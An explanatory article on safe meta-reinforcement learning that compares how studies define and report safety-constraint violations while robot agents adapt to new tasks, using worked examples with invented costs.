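# Measuring constraint violations during adaptation in safe meta-reinforcement learning

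## What is recorded when an agent adapts under a safety constraint

Safe meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience while keeping some measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. The intended applications are usually robots, vehicles or medical treatment. The agent does part of its learning by trial and error after deployment, so it makes errors in the new task itself. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) therefore holds that the safety constraint must cover the whole process of adaptation as well as the agent's final behaviour. An experiment that checks this has to record the amount of unsafe behaviour in every episode, starting with the agent's first in the new task.

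### Reward, cost and limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, and the agent learns by changing its policy to maximize the expected total reward of an episode. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next.

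*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) uses a task with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot loses reward the further its speed strays from a target, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 3. It also has a speed limit of 1.5. It can run at a target speed of 1.2 without breaking the limit, but if the target is 2.5, it breaks the limit at every time step it spends at that speed.

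A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, which marks unsafe behaviour. For HalfCheetah the simplest cost is 1 for each time step above the speed limit and 0 for every other time step. The total cost of an episode is then the number of unsafe time steps, which is also the safety figure that Li and colleagues report. The agent's problem is to find a policy that

maximises E[total reward of an episode] subject to E[total cost of an episode] ≤ d,

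where E stands for the expected value and d is the cost limit. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in this form, with a separate d for each task and, where a task has several costs, for each cost.

Notation differs between papers. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, write h for the limit, and Moeini and colleagues write δ. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, reverse the sign in their theory, where a safe policy has a constraint value of at least zero, but use a cost of at most 1.5 in their experiment. The papers also define total cost differently. Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Ni and Kamgarpour apply a discount factor, so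 a cost late in the episode counts less than an early one, whereas Moeini and colleagues simply add up the costs. A limit of 10 therefore allows different amounts of cost under the two definitions.

The CMDP constraint limits an expected value, which is an average over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed d in a particular episode. Li and colleagues reject the CMDP for this reason and require every state the agent visits to be safe. Their requirement gives one of several competing definitions of a violation.

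### Learning across tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning uses practice on many tasks to produce a procedure for learning new ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy for one task. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot chef that has to work in a kitchen it has never seen. Training from scratch in each customer's kitchen would take too long, and an untrained robot's random behaviour could be dangerous. A robot that has practised in many different kitchens can concentrate on what is unusual about the new one.

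A task is one CMDP from a family whose members may differ in their goals, dynamics, hazards or limits. In the HalfCheetah family, tasks differ only in the target speed, which the robot isn't told and has to work out from the reward. A probability distribution called the task distribution determines which tasks the agent meets.

Learning then takes place in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to a single task. In the outer loop, called meta-training, an algorithm draws tasks from the distribution, lets the agent adapt to each, and adjusts what the agent carries from task to task so that it adapts better to the next one. In the meta-test that follows, the agent adapts to tasks that the researchers kept out of meta-training. Li and colleagues use 100 HalfCheetah tasks for meta-training and another 30 for the meta-test, each with its own target speed.

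Safety has a different standing in the two phases. Ni and Kamgarpour place meta-training in a simulator, where the agent may violate constraints freely, and treat the meta-test as the agent's encounter with the real world, where it may not. Their requirement is strict: every policy that the agent deploys on the test task, from the first to the last, must satisfy the constraint. Cho and Sun also plot costs from meta-training, but a claim that an agent adapts safely to new tasks rests on its costs in the meta-test. (In all of these studies the meta-test is itself a simulation, standing in for deployment.)

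### Two ways of adapting

Agents adapt to a new task in one of two ways, and the choice affects what an experimenter can record.

One way is to update the policy by gradient steps. The best-known example is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Beck and colleagues describe as follows. The agent enters the new task with initial policy parameters φ₀ and collects some episodes with them. From those episodes it estimates in which direction the parameters should move to raise the expected reward, J, and takes a step of size α in that direction:

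φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇J(φ₀).

The agent can then collect new episodes with φ₁ and repeat the step. Meta-training aims to find a φ₀ from which one or a few such steps lead to a good policy on any task in the distribution.

Plain MAML does not account for cost. Safe variants change the update, the starting policy or both. Cho and Sun use constrained policy optimisation, an update that increases reward as much as possible while staying close to the current policy and keeping estimated cost under the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update only reduces cost. During meta-training, their agent makes five such updates on each task. Khattar and colleagues build on an algorithm that raises reward when the constraints hold and lowers a violated cost when they do not. Both methods can repair a policy that is already over its limit, but only after the agent has run episodes with it, and those episodes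 also incur cost. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this by training a starting policy to satisfy the constraint on every task in the distribution, then adapting it in steps that, under the conditions of their theorem, lead from one safe policy to another.

The other way to adapt is to infer the task from the history of interaction, with the network's weights fixed throughout the meta-test. In RL², the standard early example, the policy is a recurrent neural network, whose internal state changes as it takes in new data. The network receives each state, action and reward, and its internal state carries over from one episode to the next. The agent's behaviour changes with this internal state.

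Some methods infer the task explicitly. Li and colleagues train an encoder, a network that takes the history so far and returns a probability distribution over a short vector describing the task. The policy acts on a sample from that distribution. A HalfCheetah agent trained this way can start an episode with little information about its target speed and narrow it down as it receives rewards. The method of Moeini and colleagues also keeps its weights fixed. Their policy takes as input the record of earlier episodes and the cost it may still incur in the current one, which equals the limit at the start of each episode.

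Recent surveys make a similar distinction. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers gradient-based methods, then memory-based methods, and ends with DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which uses a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. *METTA* (2026) lists several other transformer methods that adapt by processing whole sequences of episodes.

In a gradient method, an adaptation step is one update, and step 0 is the policy before any update. The policy does not change between updates, so an experimenter can run as many episodes at any given step as the budget allows and average their costs. Xu and Zhu plot their meta-test results this way, over adaptation steps 0 to 15.

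An agent that adapts using its history has no such steps, and its behavior may change after every time step. Moeini and colleagues instead plot cost against episode number, so the first episode takes the place of step 0. The two correspond only roughly, because such an agent may already have adapted a good deal by the end of its first episode, while a gradient-based agent at step 0 has not adapted at all.

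### The cost record

During the meta-test, the simulator returns a cost at every time step. Time steps make up an episode, each adaptation step includes one or more episodes, and the sequence of adaptation steps on one test task makes up the adaptation period. The experimenter repeats this for each test task, then repeats the whole experiment, including meta-training, for several seeds, which are independent runs with their own random numbers. The experiment needs several seeds because two training runs with identical settings can produce agents that behave quite differently.

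Each cost in the full record therefore has five coordinates: time step, episode, adaptation step, task and seed. If a study used the 30 test tasks and three seeds of Li and colleagues, measured at the 16 points from step 0 to step 15 of Xu and Zhu, and ran one episode of 200 time steps at each point, it would record 288,000 costs. No paper prints the full record. Every published safety number summarizes such a record, and the studies summarize it in different ways.

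| Study | Horizontal axis of the meta-test plot | Combination of tasks and repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Moeini and colleagues | Episode number | Mean over test tasks |
| Xu and Zhu | Adaptation step, 0 to 15 | Highest cost on any test task |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Iteration on the test task | Mean over 10 runs, each with its own task |
| Cho and Sun | Meta-training iteration | Mean over three seeds |
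| Li and colleagues | Progress of meta-training | Mean over 30 tasks, with five tasks also shown singly; mean over three seeds |

The choice of horizontal axis makes the largest difference to what a plot shows. In the plots of Cho and Sun and of Li and colleagues, the horizontal axis is the amount of meta-training, so a reader can see whether longer training produced safer agents. These plots have no axis for adaptation, so they don't show whether an agent's cost fell between its first and last episodes on a new task. Khattar and colleagues' mathematical measure of constraint violation also leaves out adaptation. It covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end of each task, and averages over tasks.

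Papers that report results across adaptation steps usually leave out other information. Xu and Zhu plot the average reward over test tasks next to the highest cost on any of them. This is a strict way to report cost, but the task with the highest cost at step 0 need not be the one with the highest cost at step 5, so the curve may not follow any actual task. Ni and Kamgarpour draw a new task for each of their 10 runs, so the spread between runs mixes differences between tasks with the random variation of individual runs.

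Moeini and colleagues also average over the limit itself, evaluating their agent under 100 different limits, which range from 1 to 10 in one of their environments. Because the limit varies, no single line on the plot of these averages can mark the cost the agent had to stay below. A second plot partly makes up for this by showing the highest cost of any episode for each limit. This indicates how far the agent respected the limit it had, but not when in the adaptation period the worst episode came.

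Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, but a method can look safe or unsafe depending on which part of the record a study keeps. The table below illustrates this with invented costs for two methods, A and B, on the same four test tasks. Each entry is the total cost of one episode, at adaptation steps 0 to 4, for a single seed. The limit is 25 per episode.

| Method | Test task | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
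|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| A | 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| A | 3 | 55 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| A | 4 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At step 0, method A has a higher cost than method B on all four tasks. By step 4, A's cost is 10 on every task, which is lower than B's on tasks 1, 2 and 4 and equal to B's on task 3. It is unclear from these costs alone which method is safer.

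## Defining a violation

In the invented example, method B's episode on task 4 has a cost of 40, which exceeds the limit of 25. The policy may still satisfy the standard constraint, which applies to expected cost. To judge whether the policy violates the constraint, a researcher has to decide which property of its costs the limit applies to.

### Four definitions and an example

Let C be the total cost of an episode, the sum of the costs c_t at its time steps. C differs from one episode to the next even under a fixed policy, because the starting state, the agent's actions and the environment's response can all vary at random. The standard constraint compares the average with the limit:

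E[C] ≤ d.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and count this one among the most popular.

A probabilistic constraint limits how often an episode may go over:

P(C > d) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small probability that the researcher chooses. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this form alongside the expected one. If ε is 0, practically no episode may exceed the limit.

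The probability stays the same however far an episode exceeds d. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on the size of the excess, since it is the average cost of the worst episodes, those in the most costly share α. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set α to 0.1 and run 100 episodes. They sort the costs from lowest, C₍₁₎, to highest, C₍₁₀₀₎, and require

CVaR₀.₁ = (C₍₉₁₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10 ≤ d.

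Some papers instead define α as the fraction of episodes outside the tail. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), CVaR at level α averages the worst 1 − α of episodes, so the worst 10% corresponds to α = 0.9.

Under a state-wise constraint, any unsafe time step is a violation:

c_t = 0 at every time step t.

This condition does not use the limit d. Few environments with randomness allow certainty that it will hold, so Li and colleagues require it to hold with high probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise require the agent to stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − ε (they write δ for ε).

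Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes with a cost limit of 25. Ninety episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 200. Tetteh and Fleming use nearly the same example, but their ten episodes have a cost of 100.

| Definition | Value for this policy | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | at most 25 | Satisfied |
| Probability of exceeding d, ε = 0.10 | 0.10 | at most 0.10 | Just satisfied |
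| Probability of exceeding d, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | at most 0.05 | Violated |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 200 | at most 25 | Violated |
| CVaR, worst 50% of episodes | 40 | at most 25 | Violated |
| State-wise | 10 episodes with unsafe time steps | none | Violated |

The mean cost of 20 is within the limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of 200, eight times the limit. Because costs are never negative, 10% is the largest share of episodes that can have a cost of 200 when the mean is 20. But a mean-cost constraint does not cap the cost of any single episode. If each unsafe time step has a cost of 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, a policy can be unsafe at every step of 2.5% of its episodes and still meet a limit of 25.

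A policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint at 0.1 also satisfies the expected-cost constraint and the probabilistic constraint at ε = 0.1. If the worst ten of 100 episodes have an average cost of 25 or less, at least one of them has a cost of 25 or less, so at most nine of the 100 exceed the limit of 25.

Policies can rank differently under the state-wise constraint. A steady policy with a cost of exactly 20 in every episode passes every test in the table except the state-wise one, which it fails in all 100 episodes. The erratic policy in the table fails the state-wise test in only ten. If each unsafe time step has a cost of 1, both policies spend 2,000 time steps in an unsafe state. The steady policy is preferable if harm builds up over a long unsafe stretch, but the erratic policy is preferable if the first unsafe moment is a collision.

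Trained policies show similar patterns. Tetteh and Fleming tested safe reinforcement learning algorithms on navigation tasks in which a simulated robot moves among hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. On one task, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. On another, their own method had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204, almost exactly the figures in the example. But neither policy did its task well. The first earned a reward of 2.9, where three other algorithms earned about 25, and the second earned nothing. Those three algorithms had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they failed on expected cost alone.

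The probability and the tail average (CVaR) can also disagree. In a small comparison with one seed, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards. From one hazard to two, the share of episodes that stayed within the limit rose from 90% to 94%, but the CVaR also rose, from 41 to 116.

### How often and by how much

A further measure combines frequency and size. The excess cost of an episode is max(0, C − d), so an episode within the limit counts as zero and cannot cancel out an unsafe one. Its average over episodes is the product of two numbers:

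E[max(0, C − d)] = P(C > d) × (average amount over the limit in the episodes that exceed it).

For the policy in the table this is 0.1 × 175 = 17.5.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report the excess cost and the violation rate, which is the share of episodes over the limit. They study two agents that adapt using their history, without changing their weights. Safe AD learns by imitating recorded histories of a teacher adapting to tasks. A-Lag penalizes actions it predicts will be costly, and raises the penalty after each episode that goes over the limit.

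On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, A-Lag exceeded the cost limit in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%. Averaged over all episodes, both had an excess cost of about 2.2, because A-Lag's violations exceeded the limit by about 12 on average and Safe AD's by about 6. Reporting only the violation rate would make A-Lag look twice as safe, and reporting only the average excess cost would show no difference.

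### Average limits and state-wise limits

Li and colleagues reject the expected-cost constraint because it permits violations at particular states. With a cost limit of 25, their HalfCheetah robot could run above its speed limit for 25 time steps in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. They propose maximising the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state, so an episode with one unsafe time step counts the same as an episode with 200.

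Their experiments report the mean number of unsafe time steps per episode, not the probability of staying safe throughout an episode. A mean of 2 could come from two unsafe steps in every episode, which makes that probability 0, or from 200 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100, which makes it 0.99. Their method reaches near-zero means, which are less ambiguous but still don't give the probability.

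The main argument for expected cost is that it is tractable. As Wachi and colleagues explain in their survey, expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. If both use the same discount factor, an algorithm can merge them into a single signal, reward minus λ times cost, and apply ordinary reinforcement learning to it. Lagrangian methods do this, raising λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. The probability of an unsafe state anywhere in an episode does not break down into a sum over time steps, and most earlier work on it relied on approximations or extra assumptions. Probabilistic constraints have become more tractable since that survey. Mestres and colleagues extended a training method to them and used it on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although their implementation did not meet every assumption of their theory.

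Expected cost also suits some kinds of harm better than others. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recommends limits on episode totals for energy consumption and overuse of resources, and limits at every step for avoiding accidents and damage. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. A limit on each episode's total cost fits this case, but a limit on the average across episodes does not, because a car could meet it and still be stranded on one trip in ten. An average makes sense for costs that add up across episodes, such as wear on a machine or a monthly energy bill.

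A state-wise constraint also needs a task the agent can complete without any cost. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) makes this a condition for what it calls binary tasks, in which a trajectory is either safe or not, and distinguishes them from budget tasks, which permit some cost. The condition is harder to meet when the agent has to adapt. In Kwon and colleagues' navigation tasks, the robot can sense a hazard only by touching it. An agent new to the layout can't rule out a first contact unless it stays still, so some budget for exploration is hard to avoid. Li and colleagues' robot has an easier problem because its speed limit is the same in every task and only the target speed is unknown.

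In principle, an expected-cost constraint with d = 0 is equivalent to a state-wise constraint, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1. In practice, Zhang and colleagues note, agents trained with a limit close to 0 often exceed it or fail to improve. A small positive limit still bounds the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step. If each unsafe time step costs 1 and there is no discounting, this probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two kinds of constraint. An expected cost of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step, while an expected cost of 25 gives no guarantee about that share.

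### Cost signals and limits

All four definitions take the cost signal as given, but its design affects the count. The usual cost in speed-limit tasks is binary (1 or 0), so a robot just over the limit incurs the same cost per time step as one at twice the limit. A graded cost distinguishes the two. In one running task in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the cost grows with how far the robot exceeds its target speed, and other tasks in the paper assign a cost to energy use. With a graded cost, an episode total of 20 could mean many slight breaches or a few severe ones, so it doesn't give the number of unsafe time steps.

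Discounting also changes the count. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at time step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of a cost at the start. According to Zhang and colleagues, the discounted total over a very long episode is at most d if the expected cost at every step is at most (1 − γ)d, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and d = 25, this permits an expected cost of 0.25 per step. A robot could therefore be unsafe in 250 of 1,000 time steps and meet a discounted limit of 25, whereas an undiscounted limit of 25 would allow only 25 unsafe steps.

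Studies often train on discounted total cost but report the undiscounted total. For example, the algorithms Tetteh and Fleming tested learn from discounted cost estimates, while the evaluation sums costs without a discount. This is reasonable because the discount is there to help learning, and a collision late in an episode does as much damage as an early one. But a policy can then meet the discounted constraint it trained on and still violate the undiscounted one used in the reported results.

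The limit of 25 is largely a convention. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses it for speed-limit tasks because an earlier paper recommended it. A limit's strictness depends on the length of the episode. With binary cost, a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of the steps of a 1,000-step episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, use a limit of 5 for a task of at most 50 steps, which is less strict because it allows unsafe behaviour in 10% of the steps.

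Binary costs also require a threshold between safe and unsafe steps, which the researcher usually sets by hand. Li and colleagues draw HalfCheetah's target speeds uniformly, so with the speed limit at 1.5, halfway up the range, reward and safety conflict in about half the tasks. At a limit of 2.7, near the top of the range, they would conflict in only a tenth, and the same agent would probably record fewer violations.

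Some studies vary the limit between tasks, which makes mean cost a poor guide to violations. Kwon and colleagues draw a random cost limit for each run on a test task, and in the running tasks they also vary the speed threshold without telling the agent what it is. Suppose two tasks have limits of 5 and 45. An agent with costs of 15 on both has a mean of 15 and violates the first limit, while an agent with costs of 4 and 40 has a mean of 22 and violates neither. Kwon and colleagues found a similar result on HalfCheetah, where A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but exceeded its limit in 15.8% of episodes, compared with 12.3% for Safe AD. Comparing each episode's cost with its own limit before averaging avoids this problem. Even then, an excess of 10 is twice a limit of 5 but less than a quarter of a limit of 45, so a study with widely varying limits should also report the excess as a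 fraction of the limit.

### Episodes that end early

In many simulated tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so no further cost can accumulate. The fall itself often adds no cost. In the speed-limit tasks of *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, for example, a fall ends the episode, but the cost depends only on speed. An agent that falls early can therefore have a low total cost because its episodes are short.

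Measuring cost per episode can distort a plot of adaptation when episode length changes. Suppose that at adaptation step 0 a robot falls after 50 time steps, having exceeded the speed limit in 20 of them. After five updates it stays upright for all 1,000 time steps and exceeds the speed limit in 30. Its cost per episode has risen from 20 to 30, crossing the cost limit of 25, so adaptation seems to have made the robot unsafe, even though its cost per time step has fallen from 0.4 to 0.03.

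Eckel and colleagues compare two algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-LB, in the first third of training on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode, but its episodes were also much shorter. On a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.85 and SAC-LB scored 0.76, where higher is worse. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely in this phase.

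But they also report that, over all of training, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost per time step was 0.17 and SAC-LB's was 0.73, so short episodes can't account for the entire difference in cost. They don't give a separate cost per time step for the first third, which would settle the matter. The Hopper case does establish that episode length can differ greatly between algorithms on the same task, and that a curve of episode costs doesn't show it.

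More recent results have the same gap. In Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of two related algorithms on Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 7.5, well within the limit, and a reward of 517, while SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 70 and a reward of 1,164. PPO-Lagrangian's robot may have hopped slowly or fallen early. A reader can't tell which, because the results table gives reward and cost but not episode length.

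An agent may even learn to fall if falling ends the episode. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined an inverted pendulum whose controller was optimised to minimise cost, and found that early termination created a false optimum at which the controller ended the episode to avoid further cost. Lagrangian methods could have the same problem, because a large enough weight on cost makes the combined signal negative at most time steps, so a short episode scores better than a long one. The paper suggests penalising termination or adding a bonus for each step the agent survives.

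Other studies count the fall itself as the violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), any safety violation ends the episode, so an episode contains at most one. The constraint cost in *SafeExplorer* (2026) is 1 for an episode that ends in an unhealthy state and 0 for one that reaches the time limit. The undiscounted mean cost is therefore the share of episodes that end in failure, and the limit of 0.05 corresponds to one episode in 20. This removes the advantage of falling early, but episode length still matters. A robot that always falls after 50 steps and one that always falls after 900 both have one violation per episode, yet in 9,000 time steps the first falls 180 times and the second ten times.

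Cost per time step can also miss failures. If a robot with a speed limit falls over at its tenth time step without exceeding the limit, its total cost and its cost per time step are both zero, and only the episode length shows the failure. When episodes can end early, a study therefore needs to report episode length and cost per time step alongside the total cost per episode.

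## Choosing which adaptation episodes to count

In the invented comparison, methods A and B both look safe at adaptation step 4. Their costs averaged over the four test tasks are 10 for A and 21.25 for B, against a limit of 25. At step 0, A's average is 52.5, more than twice the limit, while B's is the same 21.25. A therefore looks safer if a study reports only the adapted policy, but B looks safer if the study reports the agent's first episodes on each task.

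### Four costs of one adaptation

A study can report the cost of adapting by gradient steps in four ways.

| Cost reported | Question it answers | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 policy | Is the agent safe when it enters a new task? | 52.5 | 21.25 |
| Every policy used while adapting | Is it safe at each stage of adaptation? | 52.5, 35, 20, 15, 10 | 21.25 at every step |
| Episodes that gather data for updates | How much unsafe behaviour does learning the task involve? | 30.6 per episode | 21.25 per episode |
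| Final policy | Is the agent safe once it has adapted? | 10 | 21.25 |

The data-gathering figures assume that the agent runs the same number of episodes at each of steps 0 to 3. The step-4 policy gathers no data because no update follows it. (All these averages hide B's violation on task 4, where its cost is 40 throughout.)

The cost of a policy differs from the cost of learning with it. An experimenter can estimate a policy's cost from as many extra episodes as the simulator allows. A deployed agent doesn't run those extra episodes, but it incurs the cost of every episode it learns from, and the number of these may change from step to step. If A ran 40 episodes at step 0 and 10 at each of steps 1 to 3, its average data-gathering episode would cost 40 instead of 30.6, but a plot of policy cost against adaptation step would not change. Data gathering can also be riskier than evaluation under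 the same policy, because many agents add randomness to their actions when exploring but not when being evaluated.

When an agent adapts using its history, every episode adds data to that history, so Moeini and colleagues lose nothing by plotting cost from the first episode. Leaving out early episodes would be especially misleading for Kwon and colleagues' A-Lag, which raises its penalty on costly actions after an episode exceeds the cost limit. An evaluation that started late could miss the violation and record only the corrected behaviour.

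The final policy's cost is the right one to report if engineers adapt a robot in a simulator or a fenced test area and then release it with a fixed policy, because its early violations harm nobody. A long deployment also favours reporting the final policy's cost if costs add up, as wear on a machine does. If A and B each adapt over 80 episodes and then run 10,000 more with their final policies, A's total cost is less than half of B's, despite its bad start. But if the cost measures collisions with people in a customer's kitchen, A's first few episodes may be reason enough to reject it.

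### Safe exploration

The strict requirement of Ni and Kamgarpour covers the whole adaptation period. They call it safe exploration, and they call a policy feasible if it satisfies the constraint on the test task. For an algorithm that deploys the policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K, one after another, the condition is

E[C under π_k] ≤ d for every k from 1 to K,

where C is the discounted total cost of an episode. A single infeasible policy is enough to fail. If the entries in the invented table are expected costs, A fails on all four tasks because of steps 0 and 1, while B passes on tasks 1 to 3 and fails on task 4.

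Xu and Zhu use "anytime" to mean that the agent satisfies the constraint at every adaptation step. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns learning a single task, the word means that the algorithm returns a safe policy whenever someone stops it. The two guarantees are equivalent if the agent gathers data with the same policy it would return. An agent that gathers data with a separate, more exploratory policy could return a safe policy at every stage and still violate the constraint throughout data collection.

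Safe exploration in this sense constrains an expected cost, so it has the same weakness as every such constraint. Ni and Kamgarpour's own algorithm illustrates this. Meta-training produces one cautious policy that is safe on every task and a set of candidate policies, each close to optimal for some task. At the start of each test episode, the algorithm picks a candidate with probability α and the cautious policy otherwise, and follows that policy for the whole episode. α starts at 0. If the observed rewards and costs match the predictions from meta-training for long enough, the algorithm raises α towards 1. If they don't match, it discards the candidate, chooses another and resets α to 0.

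The definition treats this random mixture as one policy. Suppose the limit is 1.5 and the expected cost on the test task is 0.5 for the cautious policy and 5.5 for the candidate. With α = 0.2, the mixture has an expected cost of 1.5 and is feasible, although the agent follows the candidate, which is far over the limit, in one episode out of five.

Even in this form, the requirement slows learning. In an appendix, Ni and Kamgarpour analyse a variant that runs the candidates from the first episode, with α = 1. They can bound its total violation over the test phase, but they can't guarantee that any particular policy is safe. In return, the main term in the bound on lost reward is smaller by a factor of (1 − γ)ξ, where γ is the discount factor and ξ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint on every task. A small margin therefore makes safe exploration expensive. (These are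 upper bounds, so the loss in practice may be smaller.)

Earlier guarantees are weaker by this standard. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Cho and Sun's guarantee covers the adapted policy but not the policies before it, and Xu and Zhu's covers every policy, but only if the test task is known. An agent in a new task has to estimate rewards and costs from its own episodes, and a bad estimate can make an otherwise provably safe update unsafe.

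Xu and Zhu's guarantee also depends on δ, the amount by which the starting policy may exceed the limit. In their conference slides, δ = 0 gives strict safety, but the theorem then compares the agent's reward only with that of a deliberately cautious optimum. A larger δ allows a comparison with the true optimum but permits a bounded violation. A claim of anytime safety should therefore include the value of δ.

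### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid, where an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal cell. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there and receives a reward of 10 at every step. The third and fifth columns contain blocks of unsafe cells, and entering one incurs a cost of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected discounted cost of an episode may be at most 1.5.

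Tasks differ only in their noise level, i. The agent moves as intended with probability 1 − i and otherwise moves in a random direction. At low noise, the best route is a shortcut up the fourth column, between the unsafe blocks. More noise makes the agent more likely to slip sideways into an unsafe cell, so a longer route along the edge of the grid becomes best. Ni and Kamgarpour draw i from the normal distribution N(0.3, 0.03), truncated to [0, 0.5].

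A policy that is safe at the highest noise level, 0.5, is also safe at every lower one, so Ni and Kamgarpour computed the optimal policy for i = 0.5 and used it as the cautious policy. They then sampled ten test tasks and compared four methods that all started from this policy: their own, Xu and Zhu's, and two constrained learning algorithms with no meta-training phase, DOPE+ and LB-SGD.

Ni and Kamgarpour report that all four methods explored safely. The methods differed in reward regret, the shortfall from the optimal policy's reward, summed over the iterations on the test task. The new algorithm's regret was about 50% lower than the best baseline's. The experiment is therefore evidence that meta-training speeds up safe learning, but it doesn't show that one method is safer than another.

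The methods start from the same policy, so this is a fair comparison of what happens after step 0. However, the results can't show which method would have found the safest starting policy on its own. Finding that policy could be the hardest part in a family of tasks without a known worst case.

The evidence for safe exploration is also weaker than the definition requires. The definition applies to each policy on each task, but the plot shows constraint values averaged over ten runs, each on a different task. If nine runs had an expected cost of 1.2 at some iteration and the tenth had one of 3, the average would be 1.38, which is below the limit even though the tenth run failed. On a grid of 49 cells with known noise, calculating the exact expected cost of every deployed policy and reporting how many were infeasible would take little computation.

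A policy can also meet the limit of 1.5 on expected cost when some of its episodes exceed it. With a discount factor of 0.9, an episode that enters an unsafe cell once at time step 5 has a cost of 5.9, and a single entry at any of the first 18 time steps puts the cost above 1.5. Most episodes therefore either avoid the unsafe cells or exceed the limit. A policy that enters an unsafe cell once, at time step 5, in a quarter of its episodes and never in the rest has an expected cost of 1.48, so it counts as feasible.

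### Reading the horizontal axis

A plot of cost against adaptation steps shows how an agent's cost changes as it adapts to a new task. If the axis starts at 0 rather than after the first update, the first point is the cost of the step-0 policy. Any later point above the limit is a violation during adaptation.

A plot of meta-test cost against meta-training iterations is harder to interpret. To produce each point, the experimenter pauses meta-training, lets the agent adapt to the test tasks and reduces the adaptation to a single number. If that number is the cost after adaptation, the curve does not show the cost of the first episodes.

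The cost of episodes before adaptation can rise even as the plotted cost after adaptation falls. Suppose that after 100 iterations of meta-training, an agent has a cost of 30 at step 0 and 28 after five updates. After 500 iterations, it has a cost of 60 at step 0 and 12 after five updates. The plotted cost falls from 28 to 12, dropping below the limit of 25, while the cost at step 0 doubles. This could easily happen in methods derived from MAML, because they train for performance after the updates, and a starting policy that explores recklessly may provide better data for those updates.

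| Study | What a point on the meta-test plot measures | Is step 0 visible? | Are data-gathering episodes included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhu | Cost after a given number of adaptation steps | Yes | Not stated in their slides |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Constraint value at a given iteration on the test task | Yes | Every policy that gathers data appears |
| Moeini and colleagues | Cost of a given episode | Yes, as the first episode | Yes |
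| Cho and Sun | Cost after few-shot adaptation, at a given stage of meta-training | No | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | Unsafe time steps per episode, at a given stage of meta-training | Unclear | Not stated |

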